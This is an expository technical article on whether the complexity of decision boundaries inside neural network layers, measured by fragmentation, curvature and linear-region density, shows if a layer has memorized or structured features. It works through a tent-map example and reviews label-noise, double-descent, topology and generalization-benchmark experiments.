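# Decision-boundary complexity inside neural network layers as a measure of representational structure

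## Decision boundaries seen from inside a layer

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each of several classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal. The boundary separates the classifier's decision regions, each containing the points it assigns to one class. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) points out that the boundary's position entirely determines how well a classifier performs. Researchers study the boundary's shape to learn why some networks do well on new data while others fail on inputs that barely differ from familiar ones.

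Most of this work studies the boundary in input space. But a network computes its scores layer by layer, and we can also draw the boundary at any layer, using that layer's activations as coordinates. The predictions stay the same at every layer, but the shape of the boundary changes, sometimes drastically. Its shape at a given layer may therefore reveal whether the network has stored patterns shared by many examples there or details of individual training examples.

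### Splitting a network at a layer

Each stage is a layer, and a layer consists of simple computing elements known as units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds them up together with a constant. Then it usually applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, write the whole chain as one repeated step, which in slightly different symbols reads

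hₗ = ReLU(Wₗ hₗ₋₁ + bₗ), starting from h₀ = x.

Here x is the input, hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, and Wₗ and bₗ are that layer's weights and constants. The layers between the input and the final scores are the hidden layers. The final layer normally has no ReLU, so each class score is a plain weighted sum. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) also follows this convention.

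A layer with 400 units turns each input into 400 numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, the space of its possible outputs.

Cutting a network after layer l splits it into two parts. The first turns an input into an activation, and the second turns an activation into class scores. The second part is itself a classifier, and any point in activation space can be fed to it directly. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the original network with layers 0 to l removed. Its decision boundary is the boundary "seen from inside" the layer.

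The definition of a decision boundary stays the same inside a layer. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the points where the two scores are equal. Only ties between the two highest scores count here, because with ten classes, two losing classes can tie without affecting the prediction. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the same boundary by the network's behaviour. In their definition, a point lies on the boundary if an arbitrarily small step can change the predicted label.

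How much the choice of layer matters is easiest to see at the last hidden layer. Only one weighted sum per class remains, so classes i and j tie where

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · a + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0,

with a the activation and wᵢ the weights for class i. That is the equation of a flat sheet (a hyperplane). Humayun and colleagues prove the two-class case: one hyperplane in the activation space of the last hidden layer, and in input space a surface pieced together from many flat fragments. With more classes, each decision region at the last hidden layer is a convex block with flat walls, and a plane cannot cut a convex block into two separate patches. All of this holds for every network that ends in such a layer, including one that has learned its whole training set by rote.

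A layer can also represent things that don't affect the decision boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives an example with two hidden units, which are smooth rather than ReLU. The class score depends only on the first unit because the second has weight zero. With the constants chosen there, the second unit makes the hidden layer most sensitive to input changes at points well away from the boundary. Since that unit doesn't affect the score, measuring the boundary can't show what it represents.

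### Slices, and the points that no input reaches

Nobody can look at a surface in 400 dimensions, so researchers evaluate the remaining network on a slice, a line or plane through the space. The usual slice is the plane through the activations a₁, a₂ and a₃ of three real examples:

a₁ + s(a₂ − a₁) + t(a₃ − a₁).

The point (s, t) = (0, 0) is the first example, (1, 0) is the second, and (0, 1) is the third. Values in between give blends of the three. Colouring each point of the plane by its predicted class gives a map of the decision regions.

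In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used this construction on images. Mouton and colleagues extended it to the hidden layers. The planes have to pass through real examples because training shapes the boundary near the data. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled pixels, they saw little besides large smooth regions. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly gives almost the same output over most of the space of possible images.

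Even a point close to the data's activations may be one that no input can produce. For example, a layer with two units might receive a single number x and compute max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). The inputs −1, 0.5 and 2 produce the activations (0, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0). As x runs over all real numbers, the activations trace a bent path that touches the triangle between these three points only at its corners. No input can produce any other point in the triangle, but the rest of the network still classifies those points.

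Real layers have the same problem on a larger scale. A layer that computes 64 values at every pixel of a 32-by-32 colour image turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. According to *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021), a map of this kind from n numbers can fill a solid piece of an m-dimensional space only if m is at most n. The layer's activations therefore form a thin sheet, and the layer cannot produce most points in the space around it. This argument does not apply to narrower layers, but photographs are a tiny fraction of possible pixel patterns, so most blends still correspond to no real image. Slices that extend beyond the triangle of examples can also contain negative coordinates, which a ReLU never outputs.

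In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the related practice of editing activations to see what they encode. They found that common editing methods often pushed activations away from anything that natural inputs produce. Sometimes this was harmless because later layers ignored the difference. In other cases, the edited activation could trigger computations that are inactive on natural inputs, leading the experimenter to draw conclusions about a mechanism the network never uses. Slices carry the same risk, because a complicated patchwork of decision regions may lie entirely among activations that no natural input produces.

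Three measures turn the shape of a boundary, or of the function behind it, into a number.

- Fragmentation is the number of separate connected patches of constant predicted class on a slice.
- Boundary curvature is how fast the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary turns as one moves along it, with zero meaning locally flat.
- Linear-region density is how closely packed the network's linear regions are, a linear region being a connected region on which a network with piecewise linear units computes a single linear function plus a constant.

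Linear regions fill the whole space, including parts far from any decision boundary. The boundary can bend only where it passes from one linear region to the next, so densely packed regions allow a complicated boundary but don't guarantee one.

Researchers are interested in these measures partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make the network's prediction wrong. Such a change moves the input across a nearby part of the decision boundary. Researchers are also interested because of the generalization gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training examples and on new ones.

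### Memorized and structured features

A structured feature is a network's representation of a pattern that many examples share, and it helps on new examples, while a memorized feature helps only with particular training examples.

The closest thing to a direct observation of both comes from a toy model in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), by Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a small network to compress inputs with 10,000 coordinates, most of them zero, into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the examples' activations formed the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. With many, the network instead arranged five of the input coordinates in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Henighan and colleagues call the first kind of representation "data point features" and the second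 "generalizing features". They suggest that overfitting might consist of using data point features, though they expect this theory to be too simple.

In realistic networks nobody can read features off so cleanly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, found no widely adopted definition of memorization and several contradictory ones. They place the distinction between memorizing and pattern learning at the level of features, then study it at the level of examples and whole models, because features are so hard for people to understand directly. The most useful definition they list is due to Vitaly Feldman. It scores a training example by leaving it out:

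memorization = P(correct on the example when training includes it) − P(correct on it when training omits it).

If a network classifies an odd-looking cat correctly only when that exact picture was in the training set, the network gets a score near one. However, the score is defined in terms of examples and does not locate anything in a layer.

Experimenters get around this by setting up training so that they know what the network must have memorized. The crudest way is to assign every training label at random. No pattern then connects images to labels, so a network that fits the labels must have memorized them. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on true labels, 20 on random labels and 20 on random pixels. The networks trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images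 they made confident predictions that disagreed with one another and scored near chance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers have low rank after training on true labels, meaning that their weights use few independent directions, and much higher rank after training on random labels. Layers trained on random labels may still have structure, because the images contain edges and textures that can influence learning.

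A milder treatment corrupts only some of the labels. Mouton and colleagues changed 10% and Somepalli and colleagues 20%. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) models this mathematically, with a set fraction of random labels and a rule behind the rest, so that one can measure success on each separately. Features that memorize labels and features that capture the rule then share a layer, so the layer as a whole can't be classified as either memorized or structured. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic) with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. The wrong labels badly hurt the networks' raw predictions, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, the reduced network answered unseen sums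 almost perfectly. The discarded part mostly fitted the wrong labels. Sorting whole units into memorizing and generalizing ones worked less well.

Label corruption also brings out double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which the network can first fit all its training labels. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) brought the phenomenon to wide attention. Somepalli and colleagues reproduced it by varying the width of a standard image network, and error peaked at a width setting of 10, compared with 64 in the ordinary version. The peak is not necessarily the point of maximal memorization. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the same curve in a linear model on top of fixed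 random features, where the layer learns nothing. A measure that rises and falls with double descent may therefore reflect something other than the kind of features a layer has learned.

The remaining method keeps the labels unchanged and continues training after the network has fitted them. On some tasks this produces grokking, in which accuracy on the training data reaches nearly 100% early, but accuracy on held-out data rises from chance to the same level only after orders of magnitude more steps (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking by the times at which the two accuracies become near-perfect, the second much later than the first. In ordinary overfitting, accuracy on new data gets worse instead. Grokking lets an experimenter compare the same network before and after the change, though the change is less sharp than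 the accuracy curves suggest. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as distinct events.

### The diagnostic claim

The hypothesis to test is that the rest of the network forms a simple decision boundary in a layer's activation space when that layer holds structured features, and a complex one when it holds memorized features.

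If a layer has already grouped the cats in one place and the dogs in another, the rest of the network can separate them with a few smooth boundaries. If the layer has only kept the training examples apart, with their labels scattered among them, the rest of the network has to enclose individual points in small regions. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports support for an older, related hypothesis that networks with simpler decision boundaries generalize better. That hypothesis is about whole networks. The diagnostic claim goes further, holding that boundary complexity indicates what kind of feature a particular layer contains.

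There is already evidence that the inference can fail. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) reports that a fully trained network's boundary is nearly linear in the space of its learned representations, and concludes that overfitting in deep learning need not produce the complex boundaries seen in classical machine learning. At the last hidden layer, the boundary between any two classes is flat by construction, regardless of what the network has memorized.

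The opposite error can occur at the input end of the network. The raw input, treated as layer 0, contains no learned features, but the decision boundary there can be very complicated because the network has not yet done any of the work of classification.

Because depth alone can make a boundary look simple or complex, a fair test has to compare the same layer in networks of the same design that differ in how much they had to memorize.

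## A worked example: one function computed in two ways

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different decision boundaries at their first hidden layers. For example, the two small networks below each take a number x between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of two classes.

### The function

The example starts from the tent map,

T(x) = 2·min(x, 1 − x).

The graph of T rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T folds the interval [0, 1] in half and stretches it back to full length. T sends x and 1 − x to the same point, so they give the same result at every later step.

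Now we apply T three times and put x in class 1 if the result exceeds 1/2 and in class 0 otherwise. Each application doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so after three there are eight. The pieces alternately climb from 0 to 1 and drop from 1 to 0, and each crosses 1/2 once. The decision boundary in input space is therefore the eight points 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, ..., 15/16, which separate nine intervals, five of class 0 and four of class 1.

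*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses repeated tent maps to compare deep networks with shallow ones. Its training set consists of evenly spaced points with alternating labels. With eight points, the inputs are 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8 and the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The triple tent map equals the label at every point.

### Two networks that compute it

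Network A has three hidden layers of two ReLU units each. The first layer computes

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − 1/2),

and the combination 2u − 4v equals T(x). Below x = 1/2 the second unit is off and the sum climbs with slope 2. Above it, the slope is 2 − 4 = −2. The next layer takes 2u − 4v as its input and folds again, and the third layer folds once more. This works because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, the output of one tent map is always a valid input to the next.

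Network B has a single hidden layer of eight units, aₖ = ReLU(x − k/8) for k from 0 to 7, and computes

8a₀ − 16a₁ + 16a₂ − 16a₃ + 16a₄ − 16a₅ + 16a₆ − 16a₇.

The first unit gives the graph an initial slope of 8. At x = 1/8 the second unit switches on and changes the slope to −8, at 2/8 the third changes it back to 8, and so on, producing the same eight-piece zigzag.

A uses only two fewer units than B, six rather than eight, but the gap grows quickly with the number of folds. Telgarsky explains why by counting straight pieces. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q, as a wide layer does, gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other, as a deep network does, can give p times q. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) counts 2ᴸ − 1 bends in the graph after L folds, and a network with one hidden layer needs at least one unit per bend. For ten folds, B's design would need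 at least 1,023 units and A's would need 20. The same paper shows that this advantage in units disappears if we measure a network by the size of its weights, which has to grow exponentially with the number of folds at any depth.

### The boundary at each layer

After A's first hidden layer, the rest of the network applies two more folds. It predicts class 1 when T(T(y)) exceeds 1/2, where y = 2u − 4v, so its boundary lies at y = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. These are four parallel lines that cut the (u, v) plane into five strips.

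The inputs occupy only a bent path in this plane. The path runs along the u-axis to (1/2, 0) and then diagonally up to (1, 1/2). Each of the four lines crosses it twice, once on each arm, so the eight boundary points in the input become four pieces of boundary in this plane. The second and third folds each halve the number again.

| Location | Pieces of boundary | Patches of constant class |
|---|---|---|
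| Input of either network | 8 points | 9 |
| A, first hidden layer | 4 lines | 5 |
| A, second hidden layer | 2 lines | 3 |
| A, third hidden layer | 1 line | 2 |
| B, only hidden layer | 1 hyperplane | 2 |

In B, only a weighted sum remains to be computed after the first hidden layer. The boundary in that layer is the hyperplane where the sum equals 1/2, with one class on each side. The zigzag is now in the path that the inputs trace through the eight-dimensional activation space. As x runs from 0 to 1, the path bends seven times and crosses the hyperplane eight times.

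At the first hidden layer, fragmentation is 5 for A and 2 for B. Counting linear regions ranks the two networks the same way, since A's remaining network has four between y = 0 and y = 1 and B's has one. Curvature can't distinguish the networks, because each of A's four lines is straight.

A and B agree on every input, so they generalize equally well, and the difference between their first layers is not evidence about memorization. If the true classes follow the zigzag, both networks classify every new example correctly. If the eight training labels came from coin tosses that happened to alternate, both have fitted noise. In either case, the diagnostic claim implies that A's first layer has memorized features and B's has structured ones. The layers actually differ because A has done only one of three folds by this point, while B has done everything but the final sum.

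The units themselves are further evidence against the claim. A's first layer captures the symmetry that x and 1 − x always belong to the same class, which helps classify every input. Each of B's units adds one bend at one place. Telgarsky notes that a few extra units in a flat network can correct the predictions on only a few points, while in a deep network they can correct a fixed fraction of all the points. B is closer to a lookup table than A is, even though B has the flattest boundary possible.

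A and B are hand-made, and training might favour hidden layers whose arrangement reflects the task. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this holds for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. For a task that assigned items to positions in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant.

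Such arrangements were still possible in networks that had low error on new data or were robust to noise in their inputs, but networks that were robust to noise in their weights had to arrange their activations according to the task. Simulations with nonlinear networks were consistent with this. The objection therefore has some force when training favours weights that tolerate small changes, but good generalization alone isn't enough to support it.

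### A linear readout makes every class region convex

B's flat boundary is an example of a general constraint at the last hidden layer, where every class region must be convex because each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. To see why, take two activations, a and a′, that both belong to class k. At any point λa + (1 − λ)a′ between them, with λ between 0 and 1, each class's score is the same weighted average of its scores at a and a′. Class k has the highest score at both ends, so it also has the highest score at every point in between.

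A region is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) give this proof in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. They also point out that softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, does not change the regions because it keeps the scores in the same order.

A slice at this layer therefore shows at most one patch per class, and the boundary between two classes has zero curvature, with bends only at corners where a third class takes over. There is also exactly one linear region, because no ReLU layers remain to divide the space. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) shows that each ReLU layer divides its input space into convex cells, which later layers subdivide.

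None of this depends on the training data, so when fragmentation or region counts fall towards the output of a real classifier, part of that fall would occur in any network.

Tětková and colleagues measured how trained networks approach this limit. They took pairs of activations with the same predicted class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, ran these points through the rest of the network and recorded the share that kept the class. In a pretrained model that classifies human activity from wrist-sensor recordings, this share rose from about 80% at the first layer they examined to 100% at the last, where the theorem guarantees it.

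Across images, activity recordings, audio, text and blood-cell photographs, classes with more convex regions in the pretrained model tended to have higher accuracy after further training on labelled examples. But the correlation was 0.24, so convexity accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

### Rescaling a unit changes curvature and density

Another weakness of curvature and linear-region density inside a network is that they depend on the scale of the activations, which the network's predictions do not determine. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. The unit's activation becomes α times as large, which rescales the decision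 boundary along that unit's axis in activation space.

A circular boundary of radius 1 in the plane of two units has curvature 1 everywhere. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 3 turns the circle into an ellipse whose curvature is 3 at the ends of its long axis and 1/9 at the ends of its short axis. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends, but the stretch changes the angles of those bends too.

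Density is just as easy to change. In A's first hidden layer, the remaining network's linear regions are bands about 0.056 wide. Multiplying both units' activations by ten makes the bands 0.56 wide, and no prediction changes. Measurements in input space don't have this problem, because rescaling hidden units doesn't change the inputs.

Fragmentation survives rescaling, at least inside the triangle formed by three examples' activations. If D is the stretch, then

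D(a₁ + s(a₂ − a₁) + t(a₃ − a₁)) = Da₁ + s(Da₂ − Da₁) + t(Da₃ − Da₁).

The point with coordinates (s, t) on the old slice thus moves to the point with the same coordinates on the new one and keeps its class. The triangle therefore contains the same number of patches, in the same arrangement. The number may change if experimenters instead sample a rectangle around the triangle. The stretch generally turns that rectangle into a slanted parallelogram, so a new rectangle drawn around the stretched triangle covers somewhat different points.

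Other measures have the same problem. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that rescaling undermined attempts to measure how flat a network's training error is around its final weights. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) considers ranking hidden units by the variance of their activations, and shows that multiplying a unit's activations by s multiplies this variance by s². Rescaling can therefore put the units in almost any order.

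Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation over the data before measuring anything cancels the factor. Without a step like this, comparing curvature between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels is risky, because if one has larger activations, its boundary will look flatter for that reason alone.

### How layers change the shape of the data

A's successive folds have a counterpart in trained networks. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked how the data of one class change shape as they pass through the layers. They described the shape by its Betti numbers, which count an object's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollow spaces. A solid ring, for example, has one piece, one loop and no hollow spaces.

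They built three artificial data sets with known Betti numbers:

- nine discs sitting in the nine holes of a larger disc;
- nine pairs of linked solid rings, one ring of each pair in either class;
- nine balls, each inside a spherical shell of the other class, with another shell of the ball's own class around both.

The networks had between four and ten layers, mostly with 15 units per layer. For each design, the team trained at least 30 networks until each made no errors on the training data and had an error rate of about 0.01% on new data. At each layer, the team linked every activation to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points by the number of links between them. They chose the number of neighbours and the distance scale so that the method gave the right Betti numbers for the input, and kept both fixed for all the layers.

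In every data set the Betti numbers fell from layer to layer, usually until one piece remained with no loops or hollows. The linked rings took the most layers. Networks with ReLU units simplified the data fastest, and those with tanh were slowest. Tanh is a smooth function that never gives two inputs the same output, and Naitzat and colleagues attribute the merging that did occur in tanh networks to rounding errors. Making a network shallower concentrated the change in its last layers.

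The pattern was similar on real data. In a ten-layer network that separated handwritten zeros from other digits, the sum of the Betti numbers for the zeros, at the finest scale, started at 525. It fell to 1 by the sixth layer with ReLU but was still 9 at the output with tanh.

These are measurements of the data, and Naitzat and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the decision boundary only indirectly. Such measurements can miss large differences in the boundary. At the first hidden layer of both tent-map networks, A and B, the activations of class-1 inputs still form four separate pieces, but A's boundary there consists of four lines and B's of one hyperplane. The study also included only networks that generalized almost perfectly on the artificial data, so it doesn't show whether a network that had memorized its labels would simplify the data too.

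Ergen and Grillo (2023) later supplied a theory for the folding in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They generalized the tent map to any number of dimensions, using layers that cut a cube into smaller cubes and map each one onto the whole cube by scaling and mirroring. They proved that the Betti numbers of a network's decision region can grow exponentially with the number of units if depth is unlimited, but only polynomially if depth is fixed.

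The layer at which simplification happens also depends on the kind of network. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li et al., 2026) used the nine-disc data to train networks that had to reconstruct inputs as well as classify them. These networks merged the discs an average of 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same size and accuracy. Larger networks merged the discs later than smaller ones, and networks that merged them later also reconstructed inputs better. Since every network had solved the classification task, the difference in the layer-by-layer profile reflected the added task of reconstruction.

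The most serious challenge to the 2020 results is that counting pieces by nearest neighbours can treat two pieces as joined when the network has only moved them close together. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, instead calculated which inputs a ReLU network sends to exactly the same activation. Beshkov reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers with the nearest-neighbour method but found a much more gradual fall with the new one, so much of the apparent change in topology was probably squeezing and bending.

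Beshkov adds that a linear classifier needs the classes to be separable but works however many pieces each class has, which suggests that the boundary's topology is what matters. Trained networks still often merge a class's examples, and memorizing networks may do so too. Beshkov cites evidence that in memorizing networks the activations of each class shrink into smaller, lower-dimensional sets in deeper layers, and suggests that these networks may end up mapping many separate input regions to a single point.

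## Counting class regions in the hidden layers of image classifiers

Unlike the Betti numbers of the data, the number of class regions on a slice describes the decision boundary itself, where the slice crosses it. Somepalli and colleagues counted these regions in input space and found the most in networks barely large enough to fit their training labels. Mouton and colleagues repeated the count in the hidden layers, so their experiment tests the diagnostic claim fairly directly.

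### Fragmentation near the interpolation threshold

Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied the width setting k, which controls the number of filters in each layer. They trained one set of networks on correct labels and another with 20% of the labels wrong. For each network, they drew a plane through each of 1,000 triplets of images and averaged the number of class regions per plane.

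With wrong labels, the average patch count peaked sharply near k = 10, as did the error. Much narrower and much wider networks had relatively few patches. With correct labels, the error had no pronounced second peak, but the patch count still had a small peak near k = 7. This peak came slightly before the interpolation threshold, since these networks did not fit all their labels until k = 10.

Somepalli and colleagues argue that the extra patches appear because the boundary becomes unstable near the threshold and breaks up in places where fitting the labels doesn't require it. Another possible reason is that a network can't fit a wrong label without a patch of the wrong class around that image. But the widest networks in their study fitted almost every wrong label with fewer patches than the networks at k = 10, which still missed some.

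They also measured how far each of 5,000 images lay from the edge of its class region, averaging over ten random directions. From k = 10 upward, this distance grew for all images, including the mislabelled ones, so the regions around wrong labels were expanding while the error on new images fell. When the team trained the same design twice from different starting weights, the two networks agreed on most of each slice if they were narrow or wide, but much less near k = 10.

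The ordinary network (k = 64) has memorized more wrong labels than the network with k = 10, yet its decision regions are less fragmented, which fits poorly with the diagnostic claim.

### The same count inside the network

Mouton and colleagues used smaller networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, with k between 4 and 64, and a layer of 400 ordinary units followed them. One set of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its original labels and another on a copy with 10% of the labels changed. The team trained every network from three different starting points. To measure fragmentation at a layer, they did the following:

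1. Pick three training images of the same class at random and compute the layer's activations for each, after the ReLU.
2. Take the plane through the three activations and mark off a rectangle that just encloses them, with one side parallel to the line between the first two.
3. Place 2,500 evenly spaced points in the rectangle, feed each into the rest of the network and record the predicted class.
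4. Count the connected patches of points with the same class.
5. Repeat this for 500 triplets, using the same triplets for every network, and take the average.

In input space, the results matched those of Somepalli and colleagues. In each of the four convolutional layers, the number of patches again peaked near the interpolation threshold and was generally higher in networks with corrupted labels. It also fell with depth.

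The fall in region count with depth is weak evidence about features, because the convexity limit would cause part of it in any network. Comparisons at a fixed layer are more informative, but their results are mixed. Corrupted labels raise the count, as the diagnostic claim predicts. However, among networks with k above 11, all of which fitted every corrupted label, the count fell as width increased.

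The rectangle also affects the count. The triangle between the three activations fills at most half of the rectangle, so at least half of the sampled points are not blends of the three examples. A patch outside the triangle adds as much to the count as one inside it. Two patches that look separate in the slice may also be connected outside it.

Mouton and colleagues also followed networks with k = 4, 10 and 64 through training. Fragmentation was very low at the start. After the first pass through the data, it tracked the error on held-out images, even though the measurement used only training images.

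### What corrupted labels show about features

Comparing networks trained on clean and corrupted labels at the same layer shows that fitting wrong labels breaks up the decision boundary there, but not that the layer itself stores those labels. The boundary at the first hidden layer depends on every layer after it, so two networks with identical first layers would have different boundaries there if only one had memorized exceptions in later layers.

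Part of the difference may also come from the choice of images. With one label in ten changed, about 27% of random triplets contain at least one mislabelled image (1 − 0.9³). Some of the extra patches on those slices may be needed just to fit that image.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, looked at the activations directly, in a very similar family of four-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Their measure compares two sets of activations for the same images. For each image, it finds the nearest neighbour in the first set and ranks how near that neighbour is in the second. The average rank, after scaling, is close to 0 if neighbours in the first set are also neighbours in the second, and close to 1 if the two sets are unrelated.

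This measure, taken between networks that differed only in their starting weights, followed the double descent curve. The last hidden layers of two such networks were least similar near the peak in error. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer was almost the same whether the training labels were clean or moderately corrupted, but the class scores differed. Umar and colleagues conclude that label noise mainly degrades the step from the last hidden layer to the scores.

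If that is right, a wide network can memorize thousands of wrong labels while its hidden layers keep roughly the features they would have learned from correct ones. But the team compared activations on 2,000 test images, where a feature that responds only to particular training images would hardly show up. Memorized labels could also occupy a few directions in activation space without changing which images are nearest neighbours. So the result is evidence against treating the whole layer as memorized, but it can't rule out individual memorized features.

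### Ranking networks by how well they generalize

The double descent experiments vary little besides width and labels. For a broader test, Mouton and colleagues used Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a benchmark of trained image classifiers from a 2020 competition. It groups the networks into eight tasks, four for developing a measure and four for testing it. Networks within a task share an architectural family and a data set but differ in training settings and design details. The aim is to rank each task's networks by generalization gap using only the networks and their training data.

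Here the team added two measures that take the size of patches into account.

- Foreign-region coverage is the share of the sampled area in patches that contain none of the three examples.
- Foreign-class coverage is the share in patches whose class differs from that of all three.

If the examples are cats, a detached patch classified as "cat" adds to foreign-region coverage but not to foreign-class coverage. A patch the size of one grid point adds one to the fragmentation count but almost nothing to either coverage.

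To compare layers, Mouton and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher complexity also has the larger generalization gap:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a value of 0.54 means that 77% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The averages were as follows.

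| Measure | Tasks | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Development | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Fragmentation | Test | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Foreign-class coverage | Development | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Foreign-class coverage | Test | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Both measures worked best in input space in every task except Task 1. Mouton and colleagues write that performance clearly decreases from the first hidden layer to the last, except in Task 1. This holds for foreign-class coverage, but the test average for fragmentation rises from 0.16 to 0.24 because the last hidden layer also did better in Tasks 7 and 9.

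In Task 1, fragmentation had a correlation of −0.23 in input space and −0.31 at the first hidden layer, but 0.68 at the last. Task 2 showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.76, 0.62 and −0.29. Without Task 1, the development average at the last hidden layer would be about −0.04 for both measures. Mouton and colleagues suggest that deep layers are less useful because so few patches remain there that networks are hard to tell apart. This would explain correlations near zero, but not the 0.68 in Task 1.

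It is also unclear what the count can measure at the last hidden layer. If that layer feeds directly into the class scores and the network classifies all three images correctly, the whole triangle between them is a single patch because class regions in that layer are convex. Any other patch must then lie in the part of the rectangle outside the triangle.

PGDL's official score is stricter, since it measures how much information a complexity measure provides about the generalization gap once the training settings are known. In input space, plain fragmentation averaged 17.0 on this score across the test tasks, below the three leading earlier measures in the comparison, which scored between 22.9 and 27.3. The two coverage measures reached 25.9. The share of a slice covered by foreign patches seems to matter more than the number of patches.

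Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, report a much stronger relationship. They counted patches on straight lines between random pairs of training images, in networks that differed in learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each of three network designs on CIFAR-10, the count correlated at 0.98 with the generalization gap. A version of the test on the much larger ImageNet, using six further designs, gave correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Slices of two to five dimensions worked about as well as lines.

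The contrast with PGDL is probably partly due to the narrower range of networks, since Li and colleagues changed only three settings within each design. They also found that networks with similar counts had different gaps depending on whether the training images were randomly cropped and flipped. The count can therefore rank networks trained in similar ways, but no particular value shows that a network has memorized its training data.

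The correlation also depended on how long the network had trained. It was −0.53 after 20 passes through the data and reached 0.98 only after 100, while the average count rose only from 3.14 to 3.25. Li and colleagues worked only in input space, so their results don't offset the weak correlations in the hidden layers.

### Weight size and smoothness

Large weights often go with poor generalization, so fragmentation might just be a side effect of weights that grow near the threshold. Mouton and colleagues checked this by computing the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and the average absolute weight for each layer at every width.

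The norms changed steadily with width and showed no unusual change where fragmentation peaked. The average absolute weight in the first two convolutional layers did rise there, but it rose with both clean and corrupted labels, even though the networks trained on clean labels were less fragmented. Mouton and colleagues conclude that weight size alone doesn't explain fragmentation.

Even a perfect match would have been hard to interpret, because rescaling units changes the weights without changing any prediction. Li and colleagues raise this objection to weight-based measures in general. In their ResNet-18 networks, the distance between the initial and final weights correlated only weakly with the generalization gap.

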